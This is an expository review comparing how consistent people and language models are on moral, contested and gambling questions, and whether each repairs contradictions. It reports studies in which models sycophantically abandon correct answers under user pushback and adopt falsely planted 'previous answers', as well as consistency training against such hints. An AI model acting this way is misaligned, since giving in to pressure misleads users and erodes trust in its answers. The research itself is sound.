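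However, researchers often have to give the models extra instructions. In the spelling study, they told the models always to reply in the required format, so that the models would give a rating even when unsure. Such an instruction can bias a test of consistency in people's favour. If people may say "don't know" and a model may not, the model's guesses will count as changes of opinion but the people's uncertainty won't.

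The answer format can matter even more. Haonan Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* compares formats across ten models. When the models rated actions on numerical scales, their positions on a scale from −1 to 1 varied by only about 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent versions of a question, after removing repeat noise. Some models were much less consistent on yes-or-no questions. Without reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always answered "no", whether asked if it approved of an action or if it opposed it. (Some of the planned data for this model were missing.) Most of the effect came from a preference for the word "no", and the rest from a preference for the option printed second.

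The same model could look fairly consistent or very inconsistent, depending on the answer format. A study that let people use a sliding scale but made models answer yes or no would favour people. In the retest of moral dilemmas, 49% of people's ratings changed on a seven-point scale, but only 14% changed sides. Counting every changed rating for people but only changes of side for a model would instead favour the model.

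Giving people and models the same format isn't always enough, because the format may suit one of them better. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) asked people and models for one-word answers, since earlier work had shown that models did better that way. This follows Firestone's idea of a species-fair test. But if we want to know whether to trust a chatbot's advice, we should test the kind of reply its users receive, which is usually several paragraphs. Huang also had models state their decisions in their own words and used another model to classify those decisions. The results matched the numerical ratings closely, with a typical correlation of 0.87.

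### Careless answers and familiar questions

Some people who take online surveys don't read the questions. Cowley and colleagues recommend attention checks, such as very easy questions that expose careless participants. Without them, carelessness looks like inconsistency, which makes models look better by comparison. If 10% of participants choose at random between two options each time they are asked, and everyone else is perfectly consistent, about 5% of answers will change.

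The check used to screen participants has to be separate from what the study measures. If researchers excluded everyone who answered a repeated question differently, the remaining participants would look perfectly consistent. Strict screening can also overstate human consistency, though less severely, because people who pass every check may be more careful than the public.

Discarding a model's unusable replies has a similar effect. GPT-5 refused to give 236 of the 9,114 ratings requested in one part of the spelling study, too few to matter much there. But a model that answers a question about euthanasia in one wording and refuses in another has treated its users inconsistently. Leaving out the refusals hides this and makes the model look more consistent than it is.

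Finally, the questions should be new to the model. The disease problem has been famous for decades, and a model has probably read many explanations of why its two versions are equivalent. It might then give matching answers because it recognises the problem, yet be swayed as easily as anyone by the wording of a new one. Familiarity usually makes models look more consistent, but it can also make them look less so, because a model might reproduce the well-known human mistake.

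*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models' moral judgements matched people's on 30 scenarios that were in the models' training text or close to it. The researchers then made small changes to the wording that altered the meaning. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightly convicted prisoners than of wrongly convicted ones, but the models largely rated the two campaigns as equally moral. The models would have looked very stable in a test that counted only changes of answer. A good test should therefore include some changes of wording that ought to change the answer.

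Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Reddit posts from early 2025, which were less likely to be in the training text of the models they tested. Huang took 19 of his 20 dilemmas word for word from earlier studies. This makes it easy to compare the models' answers with existing human ones, but it also makes it more likely that the models had seen the dilemmas before. To get human answers to questions the models haven't seen, researchers have to write new questions and put them to both people and models, which takes more work than reusing a famous experiment.

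## Results when people and models answer the same questions

A few studies have asked people and models the same questions and measured how much their answers changed. Their results differ on whether people or models are more consistent, partly because the studies measured different kinds of inconsistency and partly because most of the comparisons were unfair to either the people or the models. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are better evidence about those models than about current ones.

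### Contested topics

The study by Moore and colleagues comes closest to testing consistency on contested questions. In 2024 they had GPT-4 write more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, counting rewordings and translations. Two of the researchers then checked 657 English questions on controversial topics and removed three rewordings that had changed the meaning.

Moore and colleagues put the questions to several models, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, and put some of them to 165 people. Of these, 84 answered related questions on one topic, and 81 answered every rewording of a question. All 165 answered in English about controversial American topics. The researchers also measured how much the models' answers changed with the language and the answer format, but had no human figures for either.

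On related questions, people's average inconsistency score was 0.29, out of a maximum of about 0.46. Llama 3 averaged 0.19, and its base version, which had only learned to predict text, averaged 0.12. Moore and colleagues concluded that the large models were at least as consistent as people, both on related questions and on rewordings.

People and Llama 3 were also inconsistent on similar topics. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and 0 on women's rights. People's scores covered nearly the same range and were also high on euthanasia and low on women's rights. The base model's scores stayed between 0.07 and 0.20, so it was slightly inconsistent on every topic. The similarity between people and Llama 3 across topics is harder to attribute to coincidence than a match between their averages.

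Moore and colleagues scored the models on their probabilities and the people on their choices, which can distort the comparison. Suppose a woman leans 60–40 towards supporting euthanasia on one question and 40–60 on the next. If she picks the side she leans towards each time, her answers conflict and she gets the maximum inconsistency score. A model that gave the same probabilities would get less than a fifth of the maximum. But if she leans 90–10 and then 60–40, she gives the same answer twice and scores 0, while the model scores more than 0.

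The method especially favors a model with no leaning. A model that gave each side a probability of 50% on every question would score a perfect 0, although its users would in effect get a coin toss. This may partly explain why the base model looked so steady. Scoring the models on single answers, like those users see, would have been fairer.

The design also favoured people because they saw all the versions of a question and could make their answers match. The models presumably answered each version separately. They still did as well as people, which is a point in their favour.

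### Moral dilemmas and the word "no"

Models did worse than people in a study of moral dilemmas. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared answers to 22 realistic dilemmas from a representative sample of 285 Americans and from versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The researchers asked the models both to give advice and to answer as if they were participants.

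When self-interest conflicted with the greater good, the models were more altruistic than people. In dilemmas that set a moral rule against a better overall outcome, the models showed a stronger preference for inaction, which psychologists call omission bias, than people did. A second study, with 490 people, found the same difference.

A person can show omission bias and still be consistent. Someone who thinks that killing is worse than letting die, for example, will favour inaction in many dilemmas. But the second study also found that most of the models tended to answer "no" even when the researchers phrased the question so that "no" recommended the opposite action. People and GPT-4o did not show this tendency.

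To see how the two biases differ, suppose a doctor must decide whether to switch off a ventilator. Answering "no" to "Should she switch it off?" favours inaction, while answering "no" to "Should she leave it on?" favours action. If a model answers "no" to the first question 80% of the time and to the second 40% of the time, it favours leaving the ventilator on 80% of the time under the first wording and 60% under the second. The average, 70%, shows a leaning towards inaction, and the gap of 20 percentage points comes from a habit of saying "no". A researcher who asked only the first question would mistake part of this habit for a moral preference. Whether an option is expressed as a "no" makes no difference to the patient, just as the option labels that changed models' answers in Oh and Demberg's experiment were irrelevant to the choice.

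PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases appeared across different models, prompting methods and types of dilemma. These models are now old, but at least one later model also tended to say "no". Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always did so when it did not reason first.

Cheung and colleagues did not find this kind of bias in people's answers to these dilemmas, although the experiments with "forbid" and "allow" suggest that people can have it.

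A model can also change sides between dilemmas without being inconsistent. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave 12 scenarios to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet and found that both sometimes favoured the best overall outcome and sometimes a moral rule. The scenarios ranged from lying on a résumé to taking one's own son off a ventilator, and many people would favour a different principle in each. The human answers came from earlier studies of 1,675 Iranian bilinguals, some of whom rated actions on a seven-point scale while others answered yes or no. The study therefore only loosely compares what people and models favour, and it is weak evidence of how consistent either is.

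### Reasoning and conversational models

Results for models in general can hide a large difference between reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and conversational models, which answer directly. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models, including both types, with 360 Americans on choices between gambles. The reasoning models included GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and the conversational models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

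The study used three pairs of gambles. One pair offered an 80% chance of $5,000 or a guaranteed $3,500, and another offered a 33% chance of $100 or a 34% chance of $96. Each pair also had a version with losses instead of gains. The researchers varied the order of the options and the kind of explanation they requested, and sometimes replaced the stated odds with a list of past payoffs. This produced 324 questions, and every model answered each one ten times.

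The order of the options had almost no effect on the reasoning models and a strong effect on the conversational ones. Ge and colleagues report that people were much closer to the reasoning models, so people were more consistent than the conversational models on this test.

This conclusion applies to people as a group, because the researchers compared the share of people who chose a gamble in each order. Individual switches in opposite directions would cancel out, so people may be more inconsistent than the comparison suggests.

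The results on gains and losses are even harder to interpret. Ge and colleagues say that conversational models are highly sensitive to gain-loss framing, while reasoning models are not and people are considerably less so. But winning $3,500 and losing $3,500 are different outcomes, whereas the two wordings of the disease problem describe the same outcome. Their score also treats someone as consistent if she chooses opposite gambles for gains and losses. Consider how it would rate three people choosing between $3,500 for certain and an 80% chance of $5,000, first as gains and then as losses:

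- Anna always chooses the better average. She gambles on the gain, because the gamble is worth $4,000 on average, and accepts the certain loss, because gambling would cost her $4,000 on average. She gets full marks.
- Ben avoids risk when he stands to gain and takes risks when he stands to lose. He accepts the certain gain and gambles on the loss. He also gets full marks.
- Carla dislikes risk in both cases, so she accepts both the certain gain and the certain loss. She scores zero.

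Carla has not been inconsistent. Ben has the tendency that Tversky and Kahneman used in 1981 to explain the disease problem, so he might well change his answer if the options were described by how many people would die instead of how many would be saved. A good score on this measure therefore doesn't show that people or reasoning models can resist a framing effect like the one in the disease problem.

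People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with those of an ideal gambler who always picks the option with the better average outcome. The correlation was 0.86 to 1 for the leading reasoning models and below 0.5 for all the leading conversational models. None of the leading models closely resembled people. The closest, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with people's choices. People may come closer to the ideal on other gambles, since Ge and colleagues think the ones they selected happened to bring out human departures from it.

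They also estimated how consistently people chose, on a scale from 0.01 (almost at random) to 1,000 (almost always the same way). The estimate was 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses, though the uncertainty intervals were wide and overlapped. Individuals may still have had firm preferences about losses, because the group's choices would also look random if people's preferences were firm but opposite.

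Reasoning models had an advantage on this task because they could calculate the answer. A 33% chance of $100 is worth $33 on average, and a 34% chance of $96 is worth $32.64. A model that works this out will choose the $100 gamble in either order. There is no similar calculation for euthanasia, so reasoning models may be less consistent on contested questions. On the ladders that Ajayi and colleagues used to test preferences, extended reasoning made all three sizes of GPT-5.4 more consistent but made GLM-4.5 less so.

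To find the cause of the difference, Ge and colleagues compared related models whose training differed. The conversational version of Qwen2.5-7B chose almost at random between losses when the question stated the odds, while a version trained for mathematics was almost completely predictable. The other model pairs suggested a similar explanation, so training in mathematical reasoning seems to matter more than size or developer. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited to a handful of model pairs and three pairs of gambles.

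Models also chose differently when they saw a list of past payoffs instead of the odds. The shift was large for conversational models, modest for the leading reasoning models, and often large for the smaller open ones. Some of the shift may have been reasonable. A gamble with a 10% chance of winning will produce no wins in 20 tries about 12% of the time, and anyone who saw such a list would have good reason to avoid the gamble. People moved in the opposite direction from the models, coming closer to the ideal gambler when they saw the payoffs.

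### Two wordings of the same outcome

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested the original kind of framing effect with four scenarios in which 600 people, $600,000, 600 pieces of municipal equipment or 600 hectares of forest were at risk. The models chose between saving a third for certain and taking a gamble that would save everything or nothing. Each scenario had one version worded as a gain and one worded as a loss, and the models answered each version 30 times in separate conversations.

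All six models chose the safe option much more often when the wording described gains than when it described losses. The gap was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 27 percentage points (97% under gain wording and 70% under loss wording), and largest for Llama 4 Maverick, at 79 points (84% and 5%). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 235B had gaps of 41 to 69 points. The gap in the 1981 experiment was 50 points, and the average for moral framing experiments on people is equivalent to about 20 points, or 10 after the correction for missing studies.

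Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students at Penn State and found a gap of 19 points, smaller than the gap for any of the six models. The researchers decline, with good reason, to compare the sizes directly, so the result does not establish that people are less affected by wording than the models are.

The students always saw the outbreak and reserve fund scenarios worded as gains, and the storm and wildfire scenarios worded as losses. A student might reasonably avoid risk with people's lives but accept it with road equipment, which would add to the gap even if the wording didn't affect her. The gain scenarios also always came first, so tiredness or boredom could have changed the answers to the loss scenarios.

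The students could also read up to four information cards about the options before choosing. The 19-point gap comes only from decisions made after opening at most one card, when they chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. But the students decided how many cards to open, and they opened at most one in 28% of the gain decisions and 54% of the loss decisions. The 69% and 49% may therefore describe rather different groups of students.

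We can remove this last problem by counting every decision. Students chose the safe option in 266 of 396 gain decisions (67%) and 221 of 396 loss decisions (56%), a gap of 11 points. This comparison still mixes the effect of wording with the effects of topic and order, and it includes many decisions by students who had already read several cards.

The models' results on the original four scenarios are easier to compare with the students' results, because in those scenarios the topic determined the wording for the models too. Without cards, every model had a gap of at least 23 points, so the models were probably more affected by wording than the students were. But the uncertainty interval for the students' 19-point gap is 8 to 30 points, so the least affected model may have been no more affected than the students.

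The cards reduced the gap more for some models than for others. With two, three or four cards, 17 of the 18 gaps were smaller than the same model's gap without cards, but only two were reliably under 10 points. GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from 60 points without cards to 36 with two, then rose to 66 with four. Most of the cards also contained reasons to avoid the gamble. Those reasons could move a model's answers towards the safe option under both wordings, which would shrink the gap without making the model less sensitive to wording.

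Wording had almost no effect on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o once they had read some cards, except in the outbreak scenario. When told that "400 people will die for certain", they still chose the safe option much less often than in other scenarios. This scenario most resembles the disease problem, so the models may have been reproducing a familiar human answer, or they may have been reacting to the mention of deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test which explanation is correct.

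Framing can also affect models' advice. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which seven models answered high-stakes questions that stated the same probability as a gain or as a loss. The wording changed the type of recommendation in about a third of cases. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few reversed the advice. This is a milder fault than the reversals in the gambling tasks, though a patient might still act differently if a chatbot gave an uncertain answer.

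All six models in the comparison with students were fairly old by late 2026 and answered without extended reasoning. Chandramouli and Gernand left out reasoning models partly because Ge and colleagues had found them largely insensitive to gain-loss framing. But Ge and colleagues had compared real gains with real losses, so neither study shows whether reasoning models are more consistent than people when a question describes the same outcome in two ways.

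### Mistakes that people and models share

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked whether the same irrelevant details mislead people and models. They gave 142 people and 46 models short problems about everyday events, each with two possible answers. In one problem, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is "colder", because the soup is not on the stove.

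People were right 71% of the time overall, but small changes to a problem could greatly change their answers. When coffee was on the table, 79% of people said it would get colder, but fewer than 1% said so when it was stew. Models often made mistakes on the same problems. Across the different types of problem, people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with that of Gemma 4 12B, one of Google's open models. For problems that differed only in the object mentioned, the correlation was 0.40.

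Some of the human "mistakes" may come from a sensible reading of the story. Coffee on a table is usually ready to drink, but stew on a table may be waiting to go on the stove, and a reader might assume that Ali turned the stove on to heat the stew. If almost everyone gives the "wrong" answer, we should suspect that they understood the question differently from its writers. The same explanation could apply to the models, which learned from text whose writers usually mention a stove for a reason.

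To test whether people were just guessing, the researchers also asked 70 other people some of the questions again later in the session. The correlation between people's accuracy the first and second time was 0.60, and the odds of an error were about 3.8 times as high on a question the person had already got wrong. Many of these errors were therefore stable, although people may have repeated some answers because they remembered them.

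This inconsistency differs from the kinds in the other studies. A person who gets the coffee problem right and the stew problem wrong both times has good test-retest stability, but she applies her knowledge of stoves inconsistently. Models that make the same error are hard to dismiss as uniquely unreliable, at least on problems like these.

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the cause inside the models. They identified components that responded mainly to the objects in a problem, such as a painting or a mountain, and others that responded mainly to its structure, such as "north of" or "south of". When they switched off the components that responded to objects, the model's answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off those that responded to structure had less effect than switching off components at random.

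They conclude that both people and models rely heavily on matching problems to familiar patterns. The experiment supports this for models, but the claim about people is an inference from similar behaviour, because nobody can switch off the equivalent parts of a person. Switching off the object components also made the models less accurate, which may partly explain why they then resembled people less.

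The strongest models behaved less like people because they made fewer mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 87% of the time. When questions have known answers, high accuracy limits how inconsistent a person or model can be. Suppose we pair problems that require the same knowledge, and call a pair inconsistent if one answer is right and the other is wrong. Each inconsistent pair contains one error, so someone who is right 90% of the time can be inconsistent on at most 20% of pairs. People were right 71% of the time on average, which puts the limit at 58%. We can't set such a limit for contested questions, because we can't say which answers are correct.

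### Cases decided by judges

Judges might seem a better comparison than online volunteers, since consistency is part of their job. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied whether the description of the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

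This design improves on most of the others by including one change that should clearly affect the answer. By ordinary legal standards, precedent should matter and sympathy for the defendant should not. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, with little success.

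GPT-4o was more consistent with the law than the judges were. People disagree about whether this made it a better judge. Some think a judge should show mercy when the rules would produce a harsh result, and they could regard sympathy as a relevant reason. Law students in the earlier experiment also decided much as GPT-4o did, and as Posner and Saran point out, few people would consider them qualified to be judges. Experience may have taught the judges when to depart from the rules, or it may have made them more confident in doing so.

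The human sample was small. Each judge probably decided only one of the four versions, so there would have been about eight judges per version, and we couldn't tell whether a given judge would have decided another version differently. GPT-4o's training text may also have included the earlier experiment.

A larger study, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges. They all chose sentences for two fictional crimes, one involving rape and the other violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did.

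But the differences among the judges are disagreement between people, not inconsistency within one person, so the comparison favours the models if we want to know how consistent an individual is. It is fairer from the point of view of a defendant who doesn't know which judge he will get. The insurance company's customers are in much the same position.

### Who was more consistent

None of these studies compares the newest models with people on contested questions. The most recent OpenAI model that any of them compared with people is GPT-5.2, which answered questions about soup and stoves. Chandramouli and Gernand used Claude Opus 5.5 to reword their scenarios but did not test it. Huang tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 on moral dilemmas, but almost all of the dilemmas came from earlier studies, so the human answers available for comparison are older too.

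The table lists the comparisons relevant to consistency. In the last column, a test is fair if it gave people and models similar questions and conditions and measured their answers the same way.

| Study | What changed or varied | Who was more consistent | How fair the test was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Wording, and related questions on one topic | Large models, or about equal | Moderately fair. It scored people on choices and models on probabilities, but people could see all the rewordings. |
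| Cheung and colleagues | Whether "no" meant acting or not acting | People, except that GPT-4o also showed no lean towards "no" | Moderately fair. Both answered the same dilemmas, but the models are old. |
| Ge and colleagues | Order of two gambles | Reasoning models and people, ahead of conversational models | Moderately fair. It used only three pairs of gambles, and pooling people's answers hides individual switches. |
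| Ge and colleagues | Gains replaced by losses | Unclear | Poor. The outcomes really differed, and the score penalises people who always avoid risk. |
| Chandramouli and Gernand | Gain or loss wording of the same outcome | Probably people | Poor. For students, the wording also depended on topic and order. |
| Studdiford and Lupyan | Irrelevant details in everyday problems | People and many models made similar errors, and the strongest models made fewer | Fairly good, but the questions had known answers and some were open to another reading. |
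| Posner and Saran | Sympathy for a defendant | GPT-4o | Moderately fair. The case was the same, but there were only 31 judges. |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* | Repeated sentences from models, and sentences from different judges | Models varied less | Poor as a test of individuals, because it compares models' repeated answers with disagreement among judges. |

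## Whether people and models notice and repair their contradictions

Suppose two women each accept euthanasia when the question is worded one way and reject it when it is worded another, and a friend shows them their answers. The first says she hadn't noticed the conflict, thinks about it and gives up one of the answers. The second sees the conflict and keeps both. The first woman's inconsistency is little reason to fault her, because she corrects it by a standard she already accepts, but the second woman's is more serious.

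Repair could therefore be the relevant difference between people and models that the parity argument has to rule out. If people usually correct their contradictions and models don't, the same inconsistency is a worse sign in a model. The parity argument is stronger if people rarely correct theirs, or if models do so just as readily. Someone who wants a stricter standard for machines will also care whether a correction lasts. Kolodny would add that a repair is worth having only if it removes the answer that goes against the reasons.

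### Seeing the answers together

*Do Whales Have Hair?* (Sommer and Lombrozo, 2025) reports two experiments at Princeton in which American adults answered sets of three related questions. One set was "Do whales have hair?", "Are whales mammals?" and "Do all mammals have hair?" Answering no, yes and yes is a contradiction. In the first experiment, with 500 participants, some people saw the questions in that order and others saw them in reverse, so that the second group had just thought about mammals when they were asked whether whales have hair. Across four such sets, 20.5% of people contradicted themselves in the original order and 8% in the reverse order.

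The researchers then showed people their three answers together and asked whether they wanted to change any. Those who had contradicted themselves had about seven times the odds of choosing to revise an answer, compared with those who hadn't. Of everyone who chose to revise, 70% picked an answer that was responsible for a conflict as the one to change. They didn't have to give a new answer, so we can't be sure the conflict would have gone away.

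Some apparent contradictions come from reading a question in two ways. A person may say that all ducks lay eggs and that male ducks don't, because she took the first question to be about species. The second experiment, with 274 participants, included sets like this to compare with the whale-like sets. When people's answers conflicted on the duck-like sets, 87% blamed their reading of the question and 8% blamed their answers. On the whale-like sets, 56% blamed their reading and 42% their answers. About 22% of all participants contradicted themselves on a whale-like set. By the strictest count, 8% of all participants did so, wanted to revise and said that their own answer had been wrong. So a little over a third of those who contradicted themselves on these sets clearly recognised and tried to repair a real contradiction.

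Sommer and Lombrozo think that inconsistency needs no special explanation, because nobody can check every belief against every other. A thousand beliefs form almost 500,000 pairs, and some contradictions, like the whale example, appear only when three beliefs are considered together. On their account, people fix conflicts only among beliefs that come to mind together. This may be why telling philosophers to reflect did not make them less susceptible to framing effects, since thinking harder about one wording doesn't bring the other to mind.

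### Conflicts that people leave in place

The question about whales has a right answer, and few people care which answer is right. Moral judgements seem harder to repair. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 719 participants in total. The studies compared directly killing one person to save many with indirectly killing one person to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged each action separately, but as better when they judged the two side by side. The reversal also appeared when the same people made both kinds of judgement.

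Other reversals depended on the task. People judged the direct killing better more often in a matching task, where participants typically supply a value that would make two options equal, than when they chose between the actions or rated them. This reversal also appeared when the same people did both tasks, and people who trusted their intuitions more were more prone to it.

So giving both answers was not enough to make people reconcile them, but giving conflicting answers is different from seeing them together. The Princeton participants could see their answers and were invited to change them, whereas someone who rates two killings separately and later compares them may never connect the tasks. If she did, she would still have to decide which judgement to keep. She might reasonably trust the side-by-side one, since it is easier to see how much the number of lives matters with a second number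 for comparison.

People do worse in choice blindness experiments, where they often fail to notice that their choice has been swapped and defend one they never made. Buckner used these experiments to argue that humans are a poor model of self-knowledge. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people in the classic study of faces noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In studies of moral and political attitudes, they noticed between a third and a half, and some defended the opposite of the position they had taken.

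Wu repeated the experiment with 50 people who were choosing the better of two AI replies, a task that companies use to train models. Four times per person, the next page showed the rejected reply as the one they had chosen and asked why they chose it. People noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant chose one explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other as "specific and accurate".

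These preferences were probably weak, since participants agreed with earlier raters only 56% of the time, barely more than chance. They also had to rely on memory because the page did not show both replies. About 40% showed some sign of awareness, so a few may have noticed a swap and said nothing. Even so, the result suggests that people sometimes stay consistent by defending whatever they believe they said. The change can also last. Wu cites experiments in which swapped choices of faces influenced later choices, and swapped political answers shifted voting intentions.

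### Models that can see an earlier answer

A model that receives both wordings of a question in one conversation can read its first answer when it gives the second. Its answers should therefore match more often than in separate conversations, though researchers don't seem to have tested this directly on contested questions. The closest evidence comes from questions with right answers, where *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were less willing to change their first answer when they could see it. To check whether the models were just copying, the researchers replaced the first answer with a wrong one. The models abandoned the replacement more often than their own answers, so copying can't be the whole explanation.

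On moral questions, which offer no such check, models may adopt an answer they never gave. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and recorded the probability each model assigned to every point on a seven-point scale. They then asked again, adding a note that the model's "previous answer" had been a different point. GPT-4o came to prefer the false answer to its real one 90% of the time, compared with 29% when the note said only that some people found that position reasonable. Newer models adopted the false "previous answer" much less often, from 12% of the time for GPT-5.4 to 42% for Qwen-3.7-Max.

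This resembles choice blindness, but a model in a new conversation has no record of its past answers and no obvious reason to doubt what it reads about them. The result still shows that agreement within a conversation can be weak evidence of a consistent view. A model that gives the same view on euthanasia under two wordings may have recognised that the two questions mean the same thing, or it may just be keeping to its first answer.

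Wu tested fifteen models that could reread the whole conversation. Each model chose between two replies and explained why, and the experimenter then calmly thanked it for preferring the other one. Nine models accepted the switch in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Most were therefore far better than people at noticing the switch, but the people had no record to reread. When the first answer was a bare letter without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the switch in 52% of cases, up from 1.5%, although six models still noticed almost every time.

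### When a user objects

We can point out a contradiction by telling a model, "You accepted euthanasia for this patient a moment ago, and nothing about her has changed." This gives it a reason to reconsider without saying which answer to give up. Asking "I don't think so, are you sure?" gives it no reason. A model repairs a contradiction when it changes its answer because of a reason, and it is sycophantic when it gives in to pressure. The two can look the same in a transcript because the model changes its answer and apologises in both cases.

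The second remark is one of the challenges that Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, used in an early test they called the FlipFlop experiment. Models answered a question, met a challenge and then answered again. Some challenges expressed bare doubt, and others cited a teacher or claimed a doctorate in linguistics. The models' accuracy fell, so the challenges did more harm than good. (Doubt from a linguist is some evidence on a question about language, but the supposed linguist gave no argument.)

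Later models have the same weakness. Wu also had the experimenter describe each model's choice correctly and then push back against it. Across the 13 models with a clean test, the median model gave in 91% of the time. Many of the models had just corrected a false statement about their choice, so they could find their earlier answer but abandoned it anyway. Wu did not test people this way, so we can't say how much more easily the models gave in than people would.

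Researchers can separate repair from sycophancy by running the same conversation twice, with users who want opposite answers. If the model ends up agreeing with each user, its final answer reflects what the user wants. If it gives the same final answer both times, and also changes its answer when given a good argument, it is probably responding to reasons.

Wang and Koch measured how far arguments move models' answers to moral questions. When a model read an argument for a position one or two points away on the other side of the scale, its average answer moved 30% to 50% of the way there. When the position was four or more points away, it moved only 7% to 24% of the way. The quality of the arguments, as rated by another model, explained little of this difference. Wang and Koch don't regard distance as evidence, and say the models have inherited a human bias. That seems too harsh, because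 it should take a better argument to turn a firm opponent of euthanasia into a firm supporter than to soften her opposition.

They also had seven of the models discuss the dilemmas, each with three copies of itself arguing assigned positions. When all three copies opposed the model, the two weaker models lost confidence in their original answer in 91.5% of cases, compared with 41.5% for the five stronger ones. With two copies against and one in favour, the stronger models mostly held firm, and three of them became more confident than when all the copies agreed with them. This apparent resistance to pressure is hard to interpret because each extra opponent also brought another argument. A model that gave way to three opponents may have been responding to what they said rather than how many there were.

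After a model had adopted a false "previous answer", Wang and Koch gave it an argument for its original view. Seven of the eight models then usually returned to that view, keeping the false answer in only 26% to 47% of cases, while Qwen-2.5, one of the weakest, kept it in 86%. But the argument always supported the model's original view, and the researchers did not test whether a bad argument would have worked as well.

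### An essay that changes its author's mind

The wish to be consistent can lead people away from the view that the reasons support. People who agree to write an essay against their own view often move towards the view they argued for in the essay, especially if they think they chose to write it. Psychologists usually attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's beliefs.

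*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o for the same pattern. GPT-4o wrote a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, or an essay on an unrelated topic in statistics. The researchers then told it to set the essay aside and rate Putin from its broad knowledge of the world. Its ratings moved towards the view it had written in the essay. In a second experiment, with 900 conversations, the researchers either ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay or told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. The gap between ratings after positive and negative essays was 1.76 standard deviations when GPT-4o was ordered to write the essay and 2.32 when it was given the choice.

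The Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports that, on seven-point scales, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher and his impact on Russia two points higher after "choosing" the positive essay than after choosing the negative one. Essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi had similar effects.

Lehr and colleagues call these effects far larger than those in people, but the comparison is unreliable. They divide the shift by the spread of the answers, and one model's repeated answers probably vary less than answers from different people. The same shift in points would then look larger in the model.

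They also concede that a positive essay in the conversation may simply make positive text more likely to follow. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) took up this point in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeating the first experiment three times and sometimes supplying the essay themselves. GPT-4o's ratings moved towards the essay's position whoever had written it. A person who changes her mind after reading someone else's essay isn't reconciling her beliefs with her own behaviour, so this result counts against dissonance as the explanation.

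Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on choice, where GPT-4o's behaviour looked most human. But their explanation can account for the roughly three-quarters of the gap that appeared without any choice. They suggest that the rest may be another case of a model reacting to small differences in a prompt. However, when Lehr and colleagues had another model rate the essays, differences in quality did not explain the effect of choice. In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues say they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also say that new data undermine the criticism. On either account, GPT-4o changed its stated view without learning anything new about Putin.

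### Training a model to ignore a hint

Developers can try to remove such changes with consistency training. The model first answers an ordinary question, and the developer then trains it to give the same answer when the prompt also contains an irrelevant hint, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The target is the model's own answer, so nobody has to mark it as right or wrong. Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, picked the hinted answer at random so that the model would learn to ignore hints rather than contradict them.

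Another version of the method trains the model's internal activity on the shared text to match across the two prompts. Yet another rewards the model for giving the hinted answer about as often with the hint as without it.

The gain carries over to new questions. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained five Google models on some sets of questions and tested them on a different exam. The models followed users' wrong suggestions less often, and training on the answers did not lower their accuracy.

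The gain carries over less well to new kinds of hint. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions of the method on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. All four made the models follow the trained hint less on unseen questions, but had a weaker effect on five other kinds of hint, such as a planted earlier answer. Training had put the hint before the question, and when it came at the very end of the prompt instead, two of the versions removed less than a tenth of the hint's influence.

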